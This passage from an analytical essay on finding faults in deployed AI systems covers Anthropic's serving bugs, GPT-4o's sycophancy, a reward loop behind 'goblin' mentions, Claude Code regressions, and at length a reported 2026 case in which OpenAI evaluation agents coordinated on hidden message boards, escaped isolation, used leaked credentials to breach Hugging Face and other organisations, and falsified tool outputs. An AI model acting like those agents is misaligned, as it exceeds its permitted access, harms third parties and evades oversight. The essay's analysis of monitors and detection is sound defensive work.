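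The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. The error was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

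Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request reached the wrong server, later ones probably would too. One user could therefore get repeated bad outputs while a colleague noticed nothing. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints contradicted one another and looked like random variation.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but staff did not immediately connect the two because the change seemed ordinary. If they had promptly checked the complaints against the change log, they would have found only part of the cause, because the routing error had already been in place for 24 days. Reversing the load-balancing change would still have reduced the harm.

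Anthropic tests its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tries changes on small groups first. It says these evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Average scores also change little when a fault affects few requests. If Claude normally passes 80% of an evaluation's 1,000 tasks, its score can move by about 2.5 points through chance. If misrouting makes a task 20 points more likely to fail, misrouting 0.8% of tasks lowers the score by 0.16 points, and misrouting 16% lowers it by 3.2 points. Even the larger drop would appear only if the test requests took the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors.

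Privacy rules also slowed the search because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce.

A change log can mislead when a genuine repair exposes an older fault, as happened with the token selection bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when Claude ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to calculations at two levels of numerical precision, which could give different results for which token was most probable. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results.

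This fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually reproduced it in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors, but they never reproduced it on Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running log of the incident, listed Sonnet 4 as affected on 9 September. By 17 September the company said only that it believed some Sonnet 4 requests could have been affected, and that it had rolled back the change there as a precaution. The other two bugs affected Sonnet 4 in the same weeks, so they could account for the complaints about it.

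The first fix for the routing error came 30 days after the error began, and it took another two weeks to reach Amazon's service. Anthropic credited detailed reports from users with helping it isolate the bugs. Reports about Opus 3 led it to extend a rollback to that model on 12 September. All figures come from Anthropic.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI reversed its sycophantic April 2025 update within days, but explaining the sycophancy was harder. A single warm reply is usually fine. Suppose two flatmates each describe the same quarrel to ChatGPT, and each hears that the other is being unreasonable. Neither will notice a problem, and a reviewer would have to read both conversations to see it.

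The earliest warning came from staff before the launch. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The team's concern was more specific than the unease among testers that OpenAI describes.

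OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable reactions of users who had tried the update. But its trials measure reactions such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. A model trained this way should do well in such trials, so the result was weaker evidence of quality than it seemed. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have measured other aspects of quality.

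The pattern was clear two days after the rollout finished, but OpenAI does not say whether usage data, user feedback or other internal signals were decisive.

OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause the flattery, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new reward based on ratings probably amplified the shift. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

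This explanation is plausible, but the rollback doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI removed all the changes at once. The company could test it by training a version with each combination of the changes and measuring sycophancy in each, but its account doesn't describe such an experiment. Testing even the three changes it named would require eight versions.

The update may not have been the whole cause either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the March version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems. If so, the update strengthened an existing tendency, and engineers who searched only the April changes would not find where it started.

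### The goblins

OpenAI traced a sillier habit much further. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked them to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming, so OpenAI did not investigate further for a few months.

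The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time staff compared different groups of responses. Users could give ChatGPT one of several personalities, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. This counted against an internet trend as the explanation, because a trend should have affected all personalities more evenly.

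The Nerdy system prompt, the obvious candidate, explained only part of the pattern. It told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness, but a third of the mentions of goblins and other creatures came from responses without it. The team then looked at training. Because some tasks might call for more goblins than others, they used Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

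To learn why the habit had spread, the team tracked it through training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although only answers given with the prompt could earn the reward. OpenAI's explanation is a loop in which training rewards playful answers, some of those answers mention goblins, and later models learn from examples that earlier models wrote. The team found many goblins and gremlins in the model-written examples used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

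After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did. Without that second result, the prompt would have looked like the cause. GPT-5.5's training had begun before the team found the source. OpenAI has since removed the reward, filtered the training data, and added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap.

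This case is better supported than the sycophancy explanation because the team checked the reward directly and then tested whether its effects spread. Retraining the same model without the reward would be a stronger test, but OpenAI does not report doing this. Because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, a later fall in goblin mentions would not show which measure worked.

### Faults that affect every run

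The search for the goblins relied on comparison with a slice that had far fewer of them. In a newly launched system, the same fault may affect every run, leaving no healthy slice for comparison. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* offers a method for this situation that uses monitors at three scopes. Some examine the documents or steps within one run, some compare whole runs, and structural monitors check whether each part of the system passes on what the next part needs.

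Many of the monitors look for outliers using a z-score,

z = (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation,

and flag most measurements that are more than two standard deviations worse than the mean. When a monitor compares runs, it leaves the run under examination out of the mean, so that one very bad run can't make itself look normal. Outliers are no help if a program misreads every document equally badly, because then none stands out. The method therefore also uses fixed rules, such as requiring that extracted details appear in the source document.

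The team tested the method on 220 simulated runs of an auditing system. Each run covered ten documents from a fictional company, and 100 runs contained one planted error, such as a wrong total. The system had two faults the team already knew about. It read every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received none.

| Scope | Findings | Typical number per run | Variation (standard deviation ÷ mean) |
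|---|---|---|---|
| Within runs | 10,136 | 45.7 from the main monitor | 0.02 |
| Across runs | 97 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| Structural | 220 | 1 | 0 |

If the number of bad outputs hardly changes from run to run, that suggests a fault common to all the runs, in this case the invoice format. Wide variation suggests a cause that differs between runs, such as missing context that matters only for some documents.

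The planted errors made no detectable difference to the findings. The invoice fault already produced so many findings in every run that runs with and without a planted error looked the same. Until engineers fix a fault like that, an operator who counts ordinary mistakes will mostly be measuring the fault. Faults that occur only under certain conditions, such as on long documents, should obscure fewer ordinary mistakes.

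The method then ranks findings as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible, a scale adapted from a U.S. military safety standard. People investigate the top two levels. In the experiment, they would have received 243 critical findings, while 10,210 marginal ones went to automated tracking. This would have cut the number of findings people had to review 43-fold, but 220 of the 243 came from an error in the simulation, leaving 23 others. The simulation had counted hidden files created by macOS as documents, so the expected count was 20 instead of 10.

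A bigger problem is that the ranking does not account for how many findings share a cause. The invoice fault damaged every run and produced 10,000 findings, but because each was minor, the method graded them all as marginal and sent them to automated tracking, with no human review. An operator would do better to combine findings with a common cause before ranking them, so that the invoice fault appears once, as a defect in the whole system.

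The experiment shows that integration defects can hide other errors, but not that they dominate early deployments in general. The team chose a system that had such defects, and its evidence from real deployments is limited to qualitative observations by practitioners. Mature services have integration defects too. In 2025, at least two years after Anthropic first offered Claude to the public, a routing error sent requests to the wrong servers.

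### When several changes coincide

Companies change their systems so often that nearly any decline will closely follow some change. In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. An analysis of 6,852 sessions, which InfoQ (2026) attributes to Stella Laurenzo, seemed to offer unusually precise evidence of why. The analysis, posted by benvanik (2026) as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from session logs. The share of hidden reasoning rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 100% a week later. It passed half on 8 March, the same day that someone independently reported the decline.

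Boris Cherny (bcherny), the head of Claude Code, replied that this change affected only what users could see, not how much Claude reasoned, and pointed to two other changes. Those two changes, the user's own activity, and the faults that Anthropic later announced all happened close together in time.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Anthropic's later account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | New model, Opus 4.6, decides for itself how long to reason | Not listed as a cause |
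| 3 or 4 March | Default reasoning effort falls from high to medium | A cause, reversed on 7 April |
| Early March | The user in the analysis runs many more agents at once | Not discussed |
| 5–12 March | Logs stop showing Claude's reasoning | Not listed as a cause |
| 26 March | A bug starts deleting earlier reasoning in some sessions | A cause, fixed on 10 April |
| 16 April | New instruction to write shorter answers | A cause, reversed on 20 April |

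The analysis itself contains evidence against blaming the hidden reasoning. Claude read 6.6 files per edit before 13 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 afterwards, so more than 80% of the fall came before the supposed turning point. The analysis also estimated that Claude's reasoning was already 67% shorter by late February, and treated the new setting as having concealed the decline.

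Other measures are hard to interpret because the user's work was changing. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but between five and more than ten, across ten projects, in early March. A program written to catch Claude stopping too early or avoiding responsibility fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But the user built the program in response to such incidents, so unless somebody also ran it on the older logs, the earlier zero is weak evidence that these behaviors were rarer before.

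Anthropic's first public explanation was incomplete as well. On 16 April, when Axios asked about the complaints, the company pointed to a post about the effort setting (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). The setting was a real cause, but it could not explain why Claude became forgetful in sessions users had left idle. A week later, the company described three causes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

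The company quickly established that customers who used its models directly through the API were unaffected, so it could focus on Claude Code and related products. The second cause was the hardest to find. Engineers had meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. Two unrelated experiments kept staff from reproducing the bug at first, and confirming the cause took over a week. The bug also made the system reprocess more text, which the company believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. This explanation is more convincing because it accounts for two apparently separate complaints, rather than matching only a date.

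For the third cause, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure what each one did. Weeks of testing before the launch had found no decline, but one test in a broader set now showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With enough tests, one score will drop by chance, although a drop in both models makes that less likely. The evidence was good enough to justify reversing the instruction, since doing so had little downside, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the decline the instruction caused.

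Some complaints may have had another cause. In a separate exchange, bcherny read five transcripts from a user whose sessions had requested high effort throughout, which ruled out the effort setting. Claude had invented details on turns where it did no reasoning and answered correctly where it reasoned at length. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how long to reason, but Anthropic's list of three causes doesn't include it. Five transcripts chosen by a dissatisfied user can't show how common this was.

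Before undoing a change, staff can predict how much of the pattern should disappear, which helps them avoid blaming all of it on a convenient cause. If the shop returns all traffic to the old database server, about 2,900 of its 3,100 monthly wrong refusals should stop. If only 1,000 stop, something else is wrong too, and staff should keep looking even though the fix clearly helped.

Blaming many small causes can also end a search too soon. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex had deteriorated. The Codex team found no single large issue and blamed a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller faults (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch says that a regression released on 1 October remained after this investigation. He reported its cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release, with benchmarks and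 a way to reproduce it. These are good evidence that the fault existed, but they don't show how many of the October complaints it caused.

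## What happens when the failure lies in many agents acting together?

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 copies of its refund agent, and each copy is supposed to work alone. All of them can save files in a shared folder of product manuals. One agent can't open an order, so it leaves a note in the folder asking for help. Another agent finds the note and replies with a staff password it came across in its own run. A third reads the reply and uses the password to pay a refund that needed a manager's approval.

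A monitor that judges one run at a time might flag the agent that paid the refund, but that agent's run doesn't show who found the password or how many others have read it. Blocking the agent would stop one refund but leave the password in the folder for the other agents to use.

Some agents in a group may do very little of the harmful work themselves. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, one of them read four files in a public dataset. According to OpenAI's technical report, those files held data that other agents had taken from Hugging Face's servers, and this agent never accessed the servers directly.

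### Signals of joint behaviour

To find joint behaviour, an operator has to compare runs. Each signal below also has an innocent explanation that the operator must rule out.

| Signal | What to compare | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Which runs write to a place and which later read from it | The operator allowed them to cooperate |
| Shared files | Files that one run creates and another opens | Both runs need the same download |
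| Similar actions close in time | How often an unusual action occurs across all runs, now and normally | A broken tool pushes every agent the same way |
| Common network destinations | Outside addresses that many runs contact without a reason in their tasks | A popular reference site |
| Information from another run | Names, passwords or answers that nothing earlier in the run supplied | The information is public, or the model learned it in training |

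Information from another run is usually the best evidence, and an operator can make it easier to recognise by putting a different random code in each run's files. If the code from the kettle run turns up in the toaster run, something carried it there. With 12-digit codes, a number an agent made up would match one of 1,000 codes only one time in a billion. The method misses an agent that passes on a password but not the code.

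Similar actions are weaker evidence of coordination. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing to the manuals folder in any given hour. If they act independently, the shop should see about one new file an hour, and 12 or more only about once in a billion hours. Seeing 12 in an hour therefore rules out coincidence, but not a common cause. If the order database fails, hundreds of agents may look for another source of the same data without communicating. Staff can check whether agents changed their behaviour when the database failed or only after reading the folder.

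A monitor can also add up weak flags across a group. If it flags 1% of ordinary runs, 1,000 runs produce about ten flags, and rarely more than 16. If cooperation between agents raised the rate to 4%, no single flag would be convincing, but a total of about 40 would stand out. The threshold for concern must still allow for shared causes, which can make harmless runs trigger flags together. With a correlation of 0.01 between runs, the standard deviation of the count more than triples, and 30 flags from harmless runs would not be very surprising.

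Comparing every run with every other soon becomes impractical. Twenty thousand agents make about 200 million pairs, so a test that wrongly linked one pair in a million would produce 200 false links. A monitor can more easily start from the places agents share, counting how many supposedly separate runs write to each file, folder or outside address and how many later read from it. A folder of manuals, for example, should have many readers and hardly any writers. Grouping conversations by similarity, as Brown and colleagues do to connect attackers' accounts, would help less with agents that are all taking the same test, because their runs look alike anyway.

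### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack arose during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, which was running the hacking test ExploitGym, mainly on a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they all downloaded software packages from the same internal service, and some found a way to leave messages there.

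*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. The three wrote it after spending six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. The main message board began on the evening of 8 July with a request for help on an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

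Most of these agents were stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. An operator who had grouped the runs by task would have seen that the trouble was concentrated in tasks the agents could not solve honestly.

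The agents had worked out the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, so they wanted to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more securely would do little to stop agents that already have them.

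On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The attack began the next day, and by that afternoon about 60% of the board's traffic was about it. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active there quickly joined in.

The agents also divided the work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might give the others useful information. A monitor that judged such an agent only by its task would record an ordinary crash or a failed test.

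The cause of one agent's action may lie in another agent's run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. An engineer who replayed only the first agent's run could find the step where it changed its mind, but not why the message was posted.

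Many of the transcripts would have looked alarming on their own. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, possibly outside its intended scope. A reviewing model could have seen from this reasoning alone that something was wrong, though it would have had to compare agents to learn that hundreds of them were working together. But OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on these evaluations.

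### What staff had already seen

Agents had been leaving messages for one another in training runs since 12 May, and staff came across parts of the problem several times before they understood it.

| Date in 2026 | What staff could see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses a message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | The team's observation does not lead to a wider response |
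| 27 June | Security software detects scanning of the research network, and responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity brings down the package service, and responders find an unauthorised account and signs of administrator access | Staff take the service offline and rebuild it, which erases the board |
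| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Security software detects unusual use of credentials | Staff investigate, and connect the agents to the attack the next day |

When leaders dealt with the outage on 5 July, they did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen agents using it in May and responders had identified it eight days before the outage. Nobody had shown the existing records to the people who could have stopped the runs. The leaders therefore repaired a broken service and allowed the evaluations to resume on 7 July.

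OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The test probably also made it harder to recognise, because staff expect agents in a hacking evaluation to behave like hackers. The company is now writing rules that require escalation when runs coordinate without authorisation. It is also building a tool to halt every run of a given type at once, because stopping hundreds of agents one by one is too slow.

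The behaviour continued after the board was erased. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed, and that model's agents built a new board on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. An operator that had stopped every agent in the original attack would still have been exposed, because the material remained after the runs that produced it had ended.

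A simple count of messages could also have hidden the increase in serious cases, because minor ones were more common. When OpenAI later searched the records of one training run behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have had, had risen sharply.

### Tracing messages back to agents

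Tracing which agent did what requires more than knowing that a board exists. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and about 1.2 million entries from the main board. Many entries were fragments of larger files, and the investigators reassembled the entries into roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they recovered links that no single transcript contained.

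To check how complete the records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that parts of many transcripts were missing. In all, they think they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct the order of events. They validated their method against exact times for only 20 tool calls.

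OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name. They are therefore a good record of how agents on the board behaved, but they can't show how those agents differed from the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Comparing the two groups would help separate the board's influence from the effect of an impossible task, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely both to find the board and to cheat.

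No one could read so much text in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The analysis was often unreliable. One AI agent missed a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, which may have made the attackers' reasoning look better than it was.

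Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which agents had falsified what their tools appeared to do. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and the disagreement remains unresolved. An investigator who also has network records can check a transcript against them.

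### What the replay proves

OpenAI has since run later versions of its monitors on the July records. In August, it said that the monitoring it had by then would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October, it reported that its expanded, layered system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and over 30 hours before the breach.

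The 30-minute figure depends on what counts as the first escape. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 76 hours later. If that extraction was the breach, an alert 30-odd hours earlier would have come on 9 July, at least a day and a half after agents first reached the internet. OpenAI probably counted from when agents broke out of their isolated environments on 9 July. Staff would still have had more than a day to stop the attack.

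The replay is good evidence that the agents' records contained enough for a monitor to recognise the problem, which suggests that the main fault was coverage. If the monitors had missed the attack even when given the full transcripts, running them on more evaluations would have achieved little.

The replay is much weaker evidence that the system would catch a different incident. By then OpenAI knew what had happened, and it had improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved for its own searches of old runs. If the monitors in the replay had the same help, they had an advantage they won't have in the next incident. The published result also lacks a false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, 20,000 harmless runs would have produced 20 false alerts for staff to deal with.

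The size of the attack also made it easier to notice. Suppose a poor monitor flags each misbehaving agent independently with a 1% chance. It would have about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of the first 50 agents on a board like this and would almost certainly flag at least one of 1,200. If only five agents were cooperating, the chance would be about 5%.

A replay also stops at the alert, on the assumption that people would have acted on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the evaluation continue.

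Wijk and colleagues did not check the August claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how effective safeguards were. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes, and that this could take weeks or months. A stronger test of the monitors would be to freeze their settings, then run them on incidents not used to improve them, mixed with many ordinary runs.

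### A live case in September

The September breach was a fairer test of detection, because nobody had pointed the monitors to a particular run. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It found a way to reach a public chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access, and sent at least 20 queries. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

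The response was much slower. *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours. *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*, from the Israeli news site Srugim, reports that an automatic mechanism for stopping suspicious runs did not work as expected, so an employee had to stop the run manually. In July, agents had gone from their first command on one Hugging Face server to running commands on several in less than two hours.

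Detection was also incomplete, despite the 15-minute figure. OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same kind of route, and its monitors had not assigned all of them the severity it expected. Mediafax reports that in some cases an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was treated as a sign that it had not got out, even though its requests had reached an outside service. A monitor needs to judge whether an agent got out separately from whether it found what it was looking for.

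The case involved one agent and one run, so it did not test whether the system can recognise a group of agents acting together. An alert on any one of them may be enough to start an investigation, but responders then have to find out quickly which other runs used the same route or read the same messages. OpenAI found additional cases afterwards, which suggests that this search did not happen automatically.

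### Searching old logs

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching its records for similar behaviour. By about the end of July it had found more agents that had breached their containment during internal tests, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, which cites Reuters.

At least one other case involved a shared board. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents exchanged messages on the site and that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the July attack had tended to create unauthorised boards of several kinds since at least May. A monitor covering only the internal package service would miss a board on a public website, although it might detect many unrelated runs contacting the same little-known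 address.

Most of the published cases do not appear to involve groups of agents. In one, on 18 June, an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and opened private files as well as public ones. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the case 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. In other cases, agents used exposed passwords to enter online services or got around subscriptions and similar barriers.

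OpenAI at first said it had notified dozens of organisations. By early October the number had passed 100, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, and the company was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. On 16 October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

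The figure of 100 is a number of organisations, not incidents. One agent may have affected several organisations, and several agents may have affected the same one. The total also depends on how much of the search is complete, so a rise from dozens to more than 100 doesn't mean agents were misbehaving more often. Readers could estimate a rate only if OpenAI reported how many runs it searched and how many true cases its search tends to miss.

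There is too much data to read all of it carefully. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues process text at up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, and at roughly four bytes per token, reading 50 petabytes would take nearly 60 years. Much of the data may not be text, but the review still has to begin with filters that take little compute, such as a search for known addresses, passwords or phrases. These filters work best for behaviour that somebody has already recognised. Randomly sampling the runs that the filters don't flag would give OpenAI some idea of what else is there.

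Such searches also depend on what future records contain. U.S. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that changes the company was making could make it harder to detect abuse and to repeat the same investigations. The July reconstruction relied on agents that wrote down their plans in detail. If later models write down less, investigators will have to rely more on the files that agents share and the addresses they contact.

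## Who can see a failure that is spread across companies?

Suppose the online shop is one of ten companies whose agents run on the same developer's model. After an update, the model sometimes mistakes a decimal comma for a thousands separator. It reads "1,250 kg" on the label of a returned coffee grinder as more than a tonne, so the shop's agent refuses to collect the parcel. A travel company's agent makes the same mistake with a suitcase and quotes a freight charge that is far too high.

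Each company confirms an average of one odd decision a month, but this month each confirms two. Chance alone would produce two or more in about 26% of months, so no company has much reason to investigate. The shop and eight other companies each have one case with a decimal comma and one unrelated mistake, and the tenth company has two cases with decimal commas. Staff at the shop would find nothing that connects their two cases.

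If the companies pooled their cases, they would have 20 where they expected ten. A total that high would occur by chance only about one time in 290. Eleven of the 20 cases would contain decimal commas, whereas an analyst would expect two if decimal commas appear in 10% of all requests. Even if the analyst checked 50 equally common features, the probability that any of them would appear in at least 11 cases by chance would be less than 1 in 10,000.

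The figure of one in 290 holds only if the ten companies agreed to pool their cases before they knew their counts. If the model has 100 customers, about 26 of them will see two or more odd cases in an ordinary month, and ten of those could easily produce 20 cases between them. The commas would still stand out, but only if the reports described what the agent had been reading.

### What each party sees

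| Party | Usually sees | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Requests and replies from many customers, and every change to the model | Whether a decision was right, and what happened afterwards |
| Company deploying it | Its own records, outcomes and complaints | Other companies' cases, and changes inside the model |
| User | One conversation and its consequences | Whether anyone else had the same problem |
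| Regulator | What companies, users and journalists report | Ordinary traffic |

The developer is best placed to count cases, but often can't recognise them. OpenAI could search ChatGPT conversations, as Sheahan did, for users whose mood had worsened, because it runs ChatGPT. But if the grinder's owner calls the shop to complain, the model's developer doesn't hear about it.

An agent can also harm an organisation that has no contract with anyone in the table. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security vendor Mitiga counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half involved actions that reached an outside party. He points out that a vendor hosting an agent holds the record of what the agent did, while the company whose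 systems the agent used holds the audit logs. Investigators need both, and they may start late. He says Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

More than 400 people discussed this division of records at a NIST workshop in May 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants stressed that responders need visibility into deployed systems and clear responsibilities across vendors. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that the workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification. Such a term could require the developer to alert all ten companies once three of them had reported similar mistakes.

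### Different models, same mistakes

A fault in the shop's own database harms only the shop's customers, but a fault in a shared model can reach every company that uses it on the day of the update. Each company will see the fault in a different form. Buying from different developers would limit the damage if their models made different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guesses.

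Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. The mistakes of accurate models were also more alike, even when the models had different makers and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

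Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key would also inflate the result, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. Such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent mistakes. The models are at least a year older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Still, the study is good evidence that a customer can't assume a second developer's model will fail differently.

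This weakens the common safeguard of having one company's model check another's. If the checker chose its wrong answers at random, it would disagree with the first model on 67% of the questions they both got wrong, and the disagreement would reveal a problem. At the average rate Kim and colleagues measured, it would disagree on only 40%. They also had models judge other models' answers, and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

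Shared errors can also add up for one person who deals with many companies. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer instead used a model picked at random from a set, around 20% got none. The job was the same at every employer, and some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for it, so the 20% does not measure error. But no employer could tell from its own rejections that an applicant had been turned down everywhere.

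Correlated errors also limit what any one developer can find by pooling its customers' cases. If models from three developers all misread decimal commas, each developer would still see only part of the pattern.

### What OpenAI can see of its customers' use

Flagged cases from customers' agents do not routinely reach OpenAI's human reviewers, so customers have to investigate most alerts themselves. NDTV Profit reports that when the system pauses a conversation, it can give the user information to review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now monitors frontier models across most internal and external settings, but it claims full coverage only for internal deployments that use tools.

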